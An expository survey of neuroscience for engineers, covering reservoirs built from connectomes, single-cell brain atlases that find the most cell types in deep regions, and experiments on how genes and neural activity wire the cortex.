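In reservoir computing, the weights between neurons in the network, called the reservoir, stay fixed. The engineer trains only a simple readout that turns the neurons' activity into an answer. Any difference between two reservoirs therefore comes from structure that existed before learning, which makes them a natural way to study inborn wiring.

Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, built reservoirs from brain scans of 524 newborns. The scans trace bundles of nerve fibres, so each map records how strongly 90 brain regions connect to one another rather than showing individual neurons. The main test was a standard sequence-prediction problem in which each value depends on about ten earlier steps.

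Shuffling a map like this changes both which regions connect and which of the connections are strong. Let $s$ be the real network's score, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the average and spread of the shuffled networks' scores. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average score when the real connections stay in place but their strengths are dealt out again by the same rule as in the shuffled networks. Then

$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \underbrace{\frac{\bar{s}-\mu}{\sigma}}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\frac{s-\bar{s}}{\sigma}}_{\text{placement of strengths}}.$$

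Across 200 adult brains, the total advantage over a degree-preserving control was 0.98, of which 0.70 came from the wiring and 0.28 from the placement of connection strengths. With two stricter controls, placement accounted for 56% and 75% of the advantage. Earlier studies of human reservoirs had reported only the total, so they overestimated how much the wiring contributed.

In the newborns, the wiring term was 2.28, and it hardly depended on whether a baby had been born at 23 weeks or at 42. The scans all took place at 37 weeks after conception or later, by the usual medical count, so they don't show how the advantage arises. The advantage isn't special to brains. Bertamini and colleagues also built small-world networks, in which most connections are local and a few random ones link distant parts, and matched them to the babies' brains in size and connection strengths. These networks did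 as well as the real maps or better on this test.

Reservoirs based on other animals' wiring give similar results. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, tested the worm's wiring under 96 combinations of settings. Its performance varied relatively little across them, which is convenient for an engineer, but altered versions that performed better were also more sensitive to the settings.

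Churchland and colleagues also point out a flaw in the usual procedure. Engineers normally rescale each reservoir so that its feedback has a standard strength. If a shuffled network's feedback starts out weaker, all its weights are multiplied by a larger factor, so the comparison mixes the effects of wiring and rescaling.

Cho and colleagues cite Yu and others, who used the whole connectome of the fly larva as a reservoir for classifying images and playing chess. They also cite McAllister and others, who found that small pieces of fly wiring did about as well as random reservoirs. The fly pieces did better when the comparison took account of total connection strength, and they were more robust to losing neurons.

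### Against ordinary networks

An engineer needs to know whether the real wiring beats the best ordinary network with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation and tuning. A shuffled connectome is a convenient baseline, but nobody would use one in practice.

The fly visual model offers the best comparison because *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same task, estimating motion in film clips. The smallest had 8,161 adjustable parameters, the same number as the fly model and its decoder combined. Its error was 1,099, compared with 1,133 for the fly model. A network that reported no motion would have an error of 1,210, and a convolutional network with about a million adjustable parameters reached 1,029.

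Dhawan warns that this isn't a fair test on unseen clips, because nobody can now establish which clips the fly model trained on. The best reconstruction is that it trained on 11 of the 16 test clips, which should have helped it. It also trained for longer, with 250,000 steps against 30,000. The fly model was about twice as hard to fool with small disturbances as the smallest convolutional network, though larger ones mostly closed that gap.

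Lappalainen and colleagues built the model to predict the activity of fly neurons, so losing on the task doesn't count against their work. But the loss is a reason not to treat a win over shuffled wiring as a win over machine learning. Dhawan also found that the 50 trained versions solve the task in different ways, although all 50 have identical wiring. Silencing T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, impaired 40 of them much more than the other ten.

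On the language task, Cho and colleagues compared the fly network with a fully connected network that had about the same number of weights but only 5,058 neurons. The fully connected network scored 8.7%, below chance, but it may have trained badly because it used the fly network's optimiser settings. They report no such comparison for addition, where the fly network needs about $25.6 \times 10^6 \times 64 \approx 1.6 \times 10^9$ multiplications to add two small numbers and sometimes gets the answer wrong.

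Two claims about real wiring have held up in the fairest available tests. Keeping reward and punishment signals apart helps learning, and the layout of the head-direction circuit helps it hold a heading. An engineer could state either one in a sentence, and theorists had proposed the circuit's ring layout long before anyone mapped it. Of the results here, only those on addition and language might require a whole map, and a control that keeps the two-way connections would be an easy way to find out whether they do.

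## Where in the brain do single-cell atlases place evolution's detailed specifications?

Shuffling tests need a wiring map, and nobody has one for a whole mammalian brain. But biologists have nearly complete catalogues of the mouse brain's cell types and a first catalogue for the human brain. These single-cell atlases show how many kinds of neuron each region has, and a region with unusually many is a plausible place to look for evolution's detailed instructions.

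### From tissue to a list of types

Nearly every cell in a brain carries the same DNA, but different kinds of cell switch on different genes. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, so a cell's RNA shows which genes it is using. To read the RNA, researchers cut out a small piece of brain, break it up into single cells or cell nuclei, and trap each one in a droplet, where all its RNA picks up a molecular tag unique to that droplet. They then sequence RNA from thousands of cells at once, and software uses the tags to build a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

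Next, the software groups cells whose rows are similar and keeps splitting the groups into smaller ones, called clusters. Researchers choose the rule for when to stop, and a different rule would give a different number of types from the same cells. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, kept splitting only while at least three genes clearly distinguished the resulting groups, so two groups of neurons that differ in only two genes count as one type.

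Breaking up the tissue destroys the record of where each cell was, so both mouse teams also measured gene activity in intact slices. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, used fluorescent probes for 500 genes that together distinguish most of the clusters. They imaged 59 slices through one mouse brain and matched about 4.3 million cells to the most similar cluster. Langlieb and colleagues laid slices on arrays of beads, each 10 micrometres wide, that capture RNA and record its position. One bead can collect RNA from several cells, so they used software to estimate the mixture of cell types at each bead, and located 1,937 of their clusters.

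Siletti and colleagues (2023) sampled about 100 places in the brains of three donors for the human atlas. They located cells mainly by where they had cut out each sample.

| | Yao and colleagues | Langlieb and colleagues | Siletti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Mouse | Mouse | Human |
| Cells or nuclei analysed | About 4.0 million | 4.39 million | More than 3 million |
| Coarser groups | 338 | 223 (neurons only) | 461 |
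| Finest groups | 5,322 | 4,998 | 3,313 |

Neurons make up 98% of the finest cell groups in Yao and colleagues' atlas and 97% in Langlieb and colleagues'. The human atlas was one of 21 papers that came out together. Others in the set compared samples from 75 people and from four other primate species, according to The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed*.

### The deep regions have the most types

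In both mouse atlases, neurons are most diverse deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and reproduction. The midbrain and hindbrain contain the brainstem, which controls functions such as breathing.

Yao and colleagues found 517 types of excitatory neuron in the cortex, including the hippocampus and the areas for smell. The midbrain and hindbrain have about 1,400 types of neuron that release glutamate (the main excitatory transmitter), serotonin or dopamine, although the cortex is 4 to 15 times larger than any other major division of the brain. Langlieb and colleagues counted how many types they needed to account for 95% of the beads in each small region. The midbrain had the highest count, followed by the hypothalamus and then two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and the medulla. Most of the types they located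 with confidence occurred in three or fewer small regions.

In the human brain, Siletti and colleagues found a varied set of neurons, mostly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, that fitted none of their other groups. They called these "splatter" neurons because of how they look on a plot. Splatter neurons were about 9% of the cells in the atlas but made up 1,145 of its 3,313 finest groups, or 35%. These fine divisions were much the same across donors, so they are unlikely to be noise. The team thinks it missed rare types, which would make the true number of groups higher.

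The result surprised Hongkui Zeng, who helped lead the work on Yao and colleagues' atlas and had assumed that the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex, as Tran reports in *A Cell-by-Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*. Siletti was also a little surprised and thought the number of types probably reflected the complexity of the brainstem's circuits, according to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023).

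Uneven sampling doesn't explain why the deep regions have more cell types than the cortex. Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the cortex, which gave them a better chance of finding rare types there. Across regions, the number of types did not follow the number of cells sequenced, even after they corrected for volume.

### More copies or more kinds

Chen and Macosko (2026), who led the team behind Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, propose an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They divide the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem (the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum) acquires skills and knowledge during an animal's life. The steering subsystem (the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum) carries inborn drives and reflexes. The striatum and pallidum are clusters of neurons beneath the cortex.

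Chen and Macosko describe how the number of types grows with the number of neurons by a power law. If a region has $N$ neurons of $T$ types, then

$$T = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \log T = \log c + \alpha \log N,$$

where $c$ is a constant. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, growth is sublinear, and larger regions have more neurons of each type. If $\alpha$ is above 1, growth is superlinear, and larger regions have fewer neurons of each type. The table below shows what happens when a region with 100,000 neurons of 100 types becomes ten times larger, using invented exponents.

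| | Neurons | Types | Neurons per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting region | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ten times larger, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1,000,000 | 158 | 6,310 |
| Ten times larger, $\alpha = 1.2$ | 1,000,000 | 1,585 | 631 |

Chen and Macosko think the learning subsystem is sublinear because its algorithms are general-purpose. The same circuit can learn faces or music depending on its input, so evolution could expand it by adding copies, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network without rewriting its code. This would also explain how the human cortex became larger than the chimpanzee's in only about six million years.

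Chen and Macosko think the steering subsystem is superlinear because each reflex or drive is a separate problem. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in sequence, at a moment that doesn't interrupt a breath. An animal can't safely learn this by trial and error, so the genome has to supply the circuit. They compare such circuits to the tax-rule code in business software, where programmers have to write out every special case. They also see the steering subsystem as the brain's reward function, which sets the learning subsystem's objectives. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch and nausea by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem.

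The fly's mushroom body, which Chen and Macosko count as a learning subsystem, fits the pattern. It has more than 5,000 Kenyon cells in three main subtypes, whereas the male fly's whole nervous system averages about 14 neurons per type.

The scaling law has less support than the contrast between regions. Chen and Macosko call the exponents sublinear and superlinear without giving their values. They compare regions within the mouse brain, which doesn't show how the number of types changes as a region grows during evolution. Measuring that would take atlases of many species made with the same method, and the deep regions are the hardest to cover. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities*, for example, covers 18 regions of a small monkey's brain but only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Superlinear growth also has to stop eventually,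 because a region can't have more types than neurons.

### What a map of the cortex would record

Chen and Macosko credit the idea of the two subsystems to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has used it to argue about which brain maps are worth making. If the cortex runs a large learning algorithm, its synapses are mostly trained parameters, the values an algorithm reaches after seeing data. A cortical connectome would record those values in one animal and provide only indirect evidence about the algorithm. Byrnes also expects a better map to add little because neuroscientists have already published an enormous amount about how the cortex is organised.

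Byrnes expects much more from maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks hundreds of separate circuits each do a specific job in their own way. Researchers have traced only a few of them, usually because of a link to disease. The hunger circuits, for instance, are relatively well known because of their connection with obesity. A connectome would cover all the circuits at once, though Byrnes thinks people would still need to interpret it and run follow-up experiments. He would particularly like maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees.

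The MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex partly supports Byrnes. The like-to-like wiring there probably depends on activity, but the inhibitory neurons' preferences for particular cell types could well be inherited. So he may be right about most synapses in the cortex but underestimate what a cortical map can add.

### Counting types is not measuring information

The number of types depends on the method. Siletti and colleagues' data contain 461 coarser types or 3,313 finer, less robust ones. Axios reported the larger figure as the number of cell types in the human brain. The two mouse atlases have similar totals, but Yao and colleagues list more than 60 types that release dopamine and 48 that release acetylcholine, while Langlieb and colleagues list 13 dopamine types and 102 acetylcholine types. The teams used different rules to decide which transmitter a cell releases, which may explain part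 of the difference. A later mouse dataset of about 1.2 million cells from young and old animals has only 847 clusters, according to the Allen Institute's *whole mouse brain taxonomy*.

Yao and colleagues tested their clusters by measuring how often software could assign cells to their original groups. Typical accuracy was 98% for the 338 coarser groups and 87% for the 5,322 finest ones, so the boundaries between the finest types are somewhat blurred.

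Gene activity can also miss distinctions that appear in wiring. The male fly map has more than twice as many cell types as either mouse atlas, although a mouse brain has about 400 times as many neurons. Fly researchers define types by shape and connections, which can separate cells that look the same by their RNA, so the higher count probably doesn't mean that flies have more kinds of cells than mice.

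These problems make the exact numbers unreliable, but they affect the ranking of regions less. Both mouse teams found the most types in the deep regions, even though they used different sequencing methods, clustering software and ways of locating cells. The human data also suggest that the deep regions have the most types.

More cell types may not mean more inherited information. They would if every pair of types had its own wiring rule. The 1,404 types in the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the forebrain in Yao and colleagues' atlas would then need $1{,}404^2$, or about 2 million, rules to connect them, while the cortex's 517 excitatory types would need only about 270,000. But closely related types may share most of their rules, and Yao and colleagues found that types in the deep regions resemble one another more than types in the cortex do. That finding fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's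 description of the steering subsystem's types as highly discrete and custom-made.

A genome may also need little extra information to specify a new cell type. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and each cell type has its own combination of them. Ten transcription factors, each present or absent, could in principle distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ types. Yao and colleagues could identify a cell's broader group with 94% accuracy from the genes for 534 transcription factors, compared with 98% from all 8,460 genes they used to distinguish types. Specifying what each type does and which cells it connects to probably takes up more of the genome, and an atlas doesn't measure either.

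Yao and colleagues also disagree with Chen and Macosko about how the cell types in the deep regions evolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that these regions have many types because they are ancient and handle survival, and that the types have changed little. Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding types there, even in the midbrain, because each one lets animals deal with a particular situation without learning. If Chen and Macosko are right, the deep regions contain recent solutions specific to each species, and an engineer would have to choose carefully which animal to copy.

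### Inherited structure in the cortex

Areas of the cortex differ in the neurons they contain, and experience alone does not create the divisions between them. Siletti and colleagues found that most types of inhibitory neuron occur throughout the cortex, while some excitatory types are concentrated in particular areas. The primary visual cortex, for example, has its own type of excitatory neuron in layer 4, the layer that receives most of the signals from the eyes. Neighbouring areas tend to have similar neurons, so gene activity changes gradually across the cortex.

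Chen and Macosko accept these differences and compare them to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the number of units in a layer. In their view, evolution adjusted the proportions and properties of the same few cell types to suit each area's input. Hyperparameters matter enough that engineers spend a great deal of computation searching for good ones. A list of the adjustments evolution made for vision, hearing and movement would be short, and it could be a useful prior.

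An adult atlas can't show how much of each difference is inherited, because experience changes gene activity too. Langlieb and colleagues found 406 genes whose activity tends to rise and fall with that of *Fos*, a gene that neurons switch on within minutes of firing more. Atlases of developing brains, which include cells from before birth, are better suited to separating the two influences. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (2026) takes another approach, measuring RNA and which stretches of DNA are accessible in nine cortical areas from six donors to reconstruct the networks of genes that control each other and make the areas differ.

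### The most useful part may be the shortest

Chen and Macosko point out that the genome also specifies the learning subsystem's algorithms. These may need few instructions, as the mushroom body's simple dopamine rule suggests. An engineer who wants a machine to learn from less data might gain more from a similar rule for the cortex than from a large number of brainstem circuits, many of which control functions a machine doesn't need, such as swallowing.

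The number of cell types in a region is a poor guide to how useful its evolved structure would be to an engineer. A high number suggests that there are many separate things to copy. The cortex and cerebellum may have few, but evolution had just as long to improve those few, and each one operates in millions of places.

The steering subsystem could still help machines learn efficiently. An inborn preference for faces, for instance, directs the learning subsystem's attention to them, which gives it plenty of examples of something important. An engineer could copy such preferences without knowing how the cortex learns. They could also influence the goals an AI system develops, which is Byrnes's main reason for studying them.

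### From a list of parts to a circuit

To copy a steering circuit, an engineer would also need to know its connections and its function. An atlas provides neither, though it contains clues about signals that travel without synapses. Langlieb and colleagues found that 81% of their cell types produce at least one neuropeptide, and 92% have receptors for more than three. In principle, researchers could use these data to map possible neuropeptide signals, as others have done for the worm. But Yao and colleagues caution that for most neuropeptides, nobody knows how the amount of RNA relates to the amount of working peptide.

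The atlas also doesn't show that a type causes thirst or nausea. Researchers learned this by stimulating cells in living animals and watching how the animals behaved. The atlases make such experiments easier by listing genes that distinguish the types. Langlieb and colleagues found combinations of genes, typically three, that single out 93% of their types. Biologists can use these combinations to design genetic tools that make only the chosen cells respond to light or a drug. Testing all of the thousands of types would still take an enormous number of experiments.

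Engineers copied the visual cortex and the mushroom body by finding one principle in each and applying it many times. Chen and Macosko warn that the steering subsystem may lack such shared principles, so researchers would have to work out its circuits one by one.

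## Which parts of cortical wiring are set by genes and which by neural activity?

To find out what the cortex is like before experience shapes it, biologists track its development and disrupt one influence at a time, for example by silencing neurons or closing an eye.

Sights and sounds cause some neural activity, but young neurons also fire spontaneously, long before an animal can see or hear. Spontaneous activity follows much the same pattern in every member of a species, so wiring that depends on it is still part of what the animal inherits. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a connection belongs to the prior just from knowing that it depends on activity.

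### Laying out the sheet

The cortex begins as a sheet of dividing cells. Small groups of cells near its edges release proteins called morphogens, which spread through the sheet and thin out with distance. Cells switch on different transcription factors depending on how much morphogen reaches them. Several of these gradients overlap, and *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) describes the result as a set of "proto-areas", rough forerunners of the adult areas. In 2001, Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove gave mouse embryos an extra source of one morphogen, FGF8, at the back of the cortex, where it is normally scarce. Some of the mice grew a second, partial copy of the area that handles touch from the whiskers.

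The dividing cells then produce neurons. Excitatory neurons climb outwards along the fibres of the cells that produced them, and each new group passes the earlier ones, so the deepest layers form first. In mice, inhibitory neurons come from a separate region below the cortex and migrate sideways into it. In humans, the cortex's own dividing cells also make some inhibitory neurons, switching from excitatory ones by the middle of the second trimester, according to The Transmitter's *Constellation of studies charts brain development, offers ‘dramatic revision’*.

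Activity seems to play at most a small part in these steps. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* mapped more than 18 million cells from the fetal cortex. The excitatory neurons of the six layers were in place three months before the layers became visible in the tissue's structure.

### How axons find their targets

In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts, turned their eyes upside down and waited for the axons to grow back. The animals recovered their sight, but a frog would lunge downwards at a fly above it and never learned to correct the mistake. Each axon had gone back to its old place in the tectum, the main visual centre of a frog's brain, even though that connection was now useless. Sperry concluded that axons and their targets carry matching chemical labels, an idea known as chemoaffinity. In 1963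 he suggested that the labels could be gradients, so that each axon would not need its own label.

Biologists have since identified many of the molecules. Axons from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, carry Eph receptors, in amounts that depend on where in the retina they start. The cells of the target carry proteins called ephrins, in amounts that rise from front to back. When the two bind, the growing tip of the axon turns away. In the simplest model, an axon with receptor level $R$ stops where the ephrin level $L$ makes the repulsion reach a threshold $S$:

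$$R \times L = S.$$

Suppose $S$ is 8 and $L$ rises from 1 at the front of the target to 8 at the back. Axons with receptor levels of 8, 4, 2 and 1 then stop where $L$ is 1, 2, 4 and 8, so they line up in the same order as in the retina. The genome has to encode only one rule and two gradients, however many axons there are. A second pair of gradients, at right angles to the first, can order the axons in the other direction.

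An axon's position evidently depends on how its receptor level compares with its neighbours', not on its own level alone as the simple model assumes. In 2000, Greg Lemke's laboratory bred mice in which about half of the retinal cells, scattered among the others, had extra Eph receptors. Under the simple model, only the altered axons should stop in a different place. Instead, the mice developed two complete maps of the retina, one behind the other. The unaltered axons had moved towards the back although their own receptor levels were normal, evidently because axons compete for space.

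Molecular gradients produce a blurred map, and spontaneous activity sharpens it. Before the eyes open, waves of firing sweep across the retina, so nearby cells fire at more nearly the same time than distant ones. Under a Hebbian rule, a target cell keeps inputs that are active together, so it ends up with inputs from one small patch of retina. In mice with a mutation that disrupts the early waves, retinal axons reach roughly the right region but branch too widely. The map recurs in every normal mouse, although genes specify only its rough outline.

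Some theorists think spontaneous activity also prepares the brain for what it will see by acting as a statistical prior, a set of expectations that new data revise. If so, spontaneous patterns should come to resemble the patterns that real stimuli produce. This happened in a recording of 16 neurons in ferret cortex, but *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* reports that the two kinds of pattern grew less alike in larval zebrafish.

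### Choosing partners and losing them

An axon that has reached the right region still passes far more dendrites than it connects to. Adhesion molecules on cell surfaces stick to particular partners and help determine where synapses form. In the mouse retina, for instance, a type of interneuron and the motion-sensitive cells it contacts both carry a protein called Sidekick-2, which sticks to copies of itself. Without the protein, the connection is much weaker.

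Neural activity can also shape wiring through adhesion proteins. In the mouse visual cortex, expression of the gene for one such protein, Igsf9b, depends on vision, and neurons in layers 2 and 3 need the protein to develop normal binocular responses. Calling this wiring either genetic or learned would be misleading, because experience affects it by changing which genes are active.

The growing cortex makes more synapses than it keeps. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in preserved human tissue and found that synapse density in the visual cortex peaks about eight months after birth, then falls by about 40% by the age of eleven. Activity influences which synapses survive. In fish, frogs and rats, drugs that block NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to change strength, stop retinal axons in the tectum from losing their surplus branches. But these drugs also interrupt chemical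 signalling that doesn't depend on spikes, so the experiments can't show that firing patterns determine which connections survive.

In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raise this objection to much of the older evidence. A more direct test is to grow a brain without neural activity.

### Brains that grow in silence

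Neurons need the protein Munc18-1 to release neurotransmitter from their vesicles. Mice without it never release any, yet their brains assemble normally, with layers, fibre pathways and recognisable synapses. The mice die at birth because they can't breathe, according to *Genetic disorders of neurotransmitter release machinery*.

Many of their neurons also die once the brain has formed, possibly because neurons need signals from one another to survive. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* suggests instead that they may die because Munc18-1 has another function. It reports abnormal amounts of 399 proteins in neurons too young to have working synapses, and few of these proteins normally respond to activity.

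A newborn mouse's forebrain has only rudimentary wiring, so newborn mice provide little evidence about its fine detail. In *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission*, Sando, Bushong and colleagues (2017) studied certain mouse hippocampal neurons that had developed with almost no release of glutamate. Some had smaller dendrites or made fewer contacts, but the neurons mostly connected to their usual kinds of partner.

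Barabási's team silenced the neurons of whole zebrafish larvae by keeping them in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. Most of the larva's brain forms during this period, which starts before its neurons become spontaneously active. The team then washed out the drug and showed the fish moving stripes. A normal larva turns to follow the stripes, which in a stream would keep it from drifting away, and 96% of its turns are in the right direction.

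Right after the drug was gone, the silenced fish turned the right way 55% of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day. The fish recovered in the dark, so they had little chance to learn from seeing. Larvae raised in darkness without the drug scored 94.9%, so vision evidently adds very little to this skill.

The slow recovery may mean that the drug takes hours to clear, or that the newly active neurons need those hours to tune themselves. To find out which, the team imaged the brains of three fish as they woke for the first time. The neurons preferred one direction of movement as soon as they responded at all, whereas neurons that were still tuning themselves should first respond to movement in any direction. Fish that had spent only an hour in the drug showed the same pattern, though they recovered sooner.

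This is strong evidence that a fish's genome can build a working movement-detecting circuit without spikes. Tricaine leaves calcium signals and the occasional spontaneous release of neurotransmitter in place, though, so the circuit may still need some activity. The silenced fish also swam less than half as often as normal ones. This may be because many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, but the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming may also need activity to mature.

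Other zebrafish experiments found a larger role for activity. *Embryonic motor activity and implications for regulating motoneuron axonal pathfinding in zebrafish* cites a mutant whose retinal cells cannot fire. By the sixth day, the axons of those cells are unstable at their targets. According to *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum*, removing a larva's eyes prevents new neurons in the tectum from joining the existing circuit, and a period in darkness impairs hunting long afterwards. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the tectum's basic pattern of connections forms without the eyes but that vision affects its fine structure. Fish may not need that fine structure to follow stripes.

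### Closing one eye or both

The classic evidence that experience shapes cortical wiring comes from Hubel and Wiesel, who sewed one eye shut in young kittens. After they reopened it, few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the loss was permanent. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. The age range in which deprivation does lasting damage is called the critical period.

When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes, the cortex was far less disturbed than when they closed only one. Barabási and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the eyes compete. If one eye is closed, the other takes over its territory, but if both are closed, neither has an advantage and the inherited wiring remains. They argue that many deprivation experiments therefore exaggerate how much a normal brain relies on experience.

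According to Gorzek and Trachtenberg's review, the role of vision in wiring the visual cortex depends on which eye the signals come from. Each half of the visual cortex receives signals from both eyes, but most of the early input comes from the eye on the opposite side of the head. Responses to that eye develop largely without vision but need it to persist. In mice, they weaken by the same amount whether that eye alone or both eyes are closed, so competition between the eyes can't be the cause. Responses to the eye on the same side appear later, need vision to develop, and depend on activity in the other eye.

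The later visual input lets the cortex combine signals from the two eyes. As vision improves the cortex's tuning, neurons that responded to one eye start responding to both, and neurons whose two inputs don't match lose one of them. This leaves neurons with closely matched inputs, which the animal uses to judge depth. A genome could hardly specify this matching in advance, because it depends on exactly how the two eyes develop.

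Blurred vision can disrupt cortical development more than no vision. In ferrets raised in complete darkness, neurons in the visual cortex develop a preference for lines at particular angles, though not quite to the adult level. If the ferrets' eyelids are sewn shut instead, so that only blurred light gets in, the preference fails to mature. The damage is mainly in layers 2 and 3, while layer 4, the main input layer, develops much as usual. Layer 4 still needs spontaneous activity from the retina, since suppressing one class of retinal cell in young ferrets prevents the preference from emerging.

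Researchers disagree about what starts the critical period. The usual account is that inhibitory neurons have to mature first, because giving young mice diazepam, a drug that strengthens inhibition, brings the period forward. Gorzek and Trachtenberg reply that these mice don't develop normal binocular neurons. They think the cortex learns from the moment the eyes open, and that inhibition helps make the changes permanent.

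They favour an explanation for the end of the critical period based on the synapses that the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, forms onto cortical neurons. These synapses lose NMDA receptors with experience and so stop changing, while synapses between cortical neurons stay plastic. Engineers do something similar when they freeze the early layers of a trained network and keep training the later ones. Evolution may have tuned the timing of this freeze in animals.

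### Where cortical areas come from

In 1988, the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that the dividing cells of the early cortex already contain a map of the future areas, which he called the protomap. Neurons would keep the identity of their birthplace as they migrated to their layers. The following year, Dennis O'Leary proposed instead that the cortex begins as a protocortex, a sheet that is much the same everywhere and becomes divided into areas when axons arrive from the thalamus. An earlier experiment supported this view. O'Leary and Stanfield had transplanted pieces of fetal rat visual cortex into the motor cortex of newborn rats, and the transplanted neurons kept axons to the spinal cord, which visual neurons normally lose.

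Mriganka Sur and colleagues produced well-known evidence that the cortex is flexible. In newborn ferrets, they removed the normal targets of retinal axons and cut the input to the auditory thalamus. Retinal axons grew into the auditory thalamus, which then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to prefer lines at particular angles, and neighbouring cells preferred similar angles, as they do in visual cortex. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets, using the normal half, to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired half could detect it, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light.

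The same cortical circuit can therefore learn to see or to hear, as the idea of a general-purpose learning subsystem would predict. But the rewired cortex had a less regular map of angles than normal visual cortex, and the animals' vision through it was less sharp. Something about auditory cortex, or about the thalamus that feeds it, was still better suited to sound.

Most researchers now think gradients set up rough areas, which axons from the thalamus then sharpen. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024, *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*) removed both eyes from four mice the day after birth to see what the eyes contribute. Four weeks later they used BARseq, the sequencing method from Zador's laboratory, to measure the activity of 104 genes in the brains of these mice and four littermates.

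The mice without eyes had the same cell types as control mice, but in different proportions in the visual areas. Given a small block of primary visual cortex from each group, a classifier could tell which came from a mouse without eyes about 90% of the time, but in most other areas it did no better than chance. The mixture of types in primary visual cortex had shifted towards that of neighbouring areas, though the area was still easy to recognise. In an earlier experiment by another research group, preventing thalamic axons from reaching the cortex erased the distinction between primary and higher visual areas. So the arrival of these axons seems to make primary visual cortex a distinct area, and the signals they carry seem to adjust its mixture of cell types.

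Removing the eyes stops both vision and retinal waves, so it can't separate their effects. Raising mice in the dark leaves the waves intact. Chen and colleagues note that dark-rearing affects mainly neurons in layers 2 and 3, whereas removing the eyes affected every layer with such neurons. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of the effect of spontaneous activity.

In the human fetus, most cortical areas blend into one another, but the boundary between the primary and secondary visual areas is already sharp by the twentieth week of pregnancy, according to the spatial map of 18 million cells. Visual experience can't have produced this boundary, but early thalamic axons might have. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a late, experience-driven origin of areas than it is for the protomap.

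### Cell types that appear after birth

*Continuous cell-type diversification in mouse visual cortex development* (*Nature*, 2025) measured gene activity in 568,654 cells from mice at closely spaced ages, from eleven and a half days after conception to eight weeks after birth. It also measured both gene activity and DNA accessibility in another 200,061 cell nuclei. The close spacing of ages let software reconstruct how a few early cell types branch into many later ones.

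All the main cell classes and nearly all the subclasses arise before birth. Finer types keep appearing for weeks afterwards, with peaks when the eyes open and when the critical period begins. This timing is consistent with experience helping cortical neurons finish specialising, but a genetic program running on a fixed schedule could produce the same peaks.

*Establishing a continuum of cell types in the visual cortex* found that excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse visual cortex vary smoothly with depth instead of falling into separate types. An inherited program sets up a crude version of this gradient in the first week after birth, before the eyes open. Vision then adds a second pattern by switching on genes linked to synapses and plasticity. Neurons at different depths send their axons to different higher visual areas, and raising mice in darkness disrupts some of those projections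 but spares others. So genes do not entirely determine even the long-distance wiring, at least within the visual cortex.

Two further datasets point to the same layers. *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas of sensory-dependent gene expression* (Xavier, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,268 genes that visual stimulation switches on in the visual cortex of young mice. The response was strongest in the excitatory neurons of layers 2 and 3. *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* (2026) compared normal and dark-reared mice at five ages. Darkness changed gene activity in neurons most at 21 days after birth, during the critical period, and at 35 days, as the period closed. It also changed gene activity in astrocytes, a type of glia.

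Unlike those in the cortex, inhibitory neurons in the deeper hypothalamus and septum diversify mostly before birth, The Transmitter reports. In parts of the hypothalamus, they diversify soon after they form. We would expect this timing if the steering subsystem has to work at birth and the learning subsystem can develop later. Gregg Wildenberg of the University of Chicago told the magazine that the cortex's delay may give the environment longer to shape its circuits.

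Another paper in the collection followed inhibitory neurons in 12 mammals, from mice to humans, and found the same initial classes in all of them. Species differ in how those classes develop later. So an engineer could probably study the early steps in mice, where experiments are far easier, without missing much that matters in people.

### What an engineer could take from development

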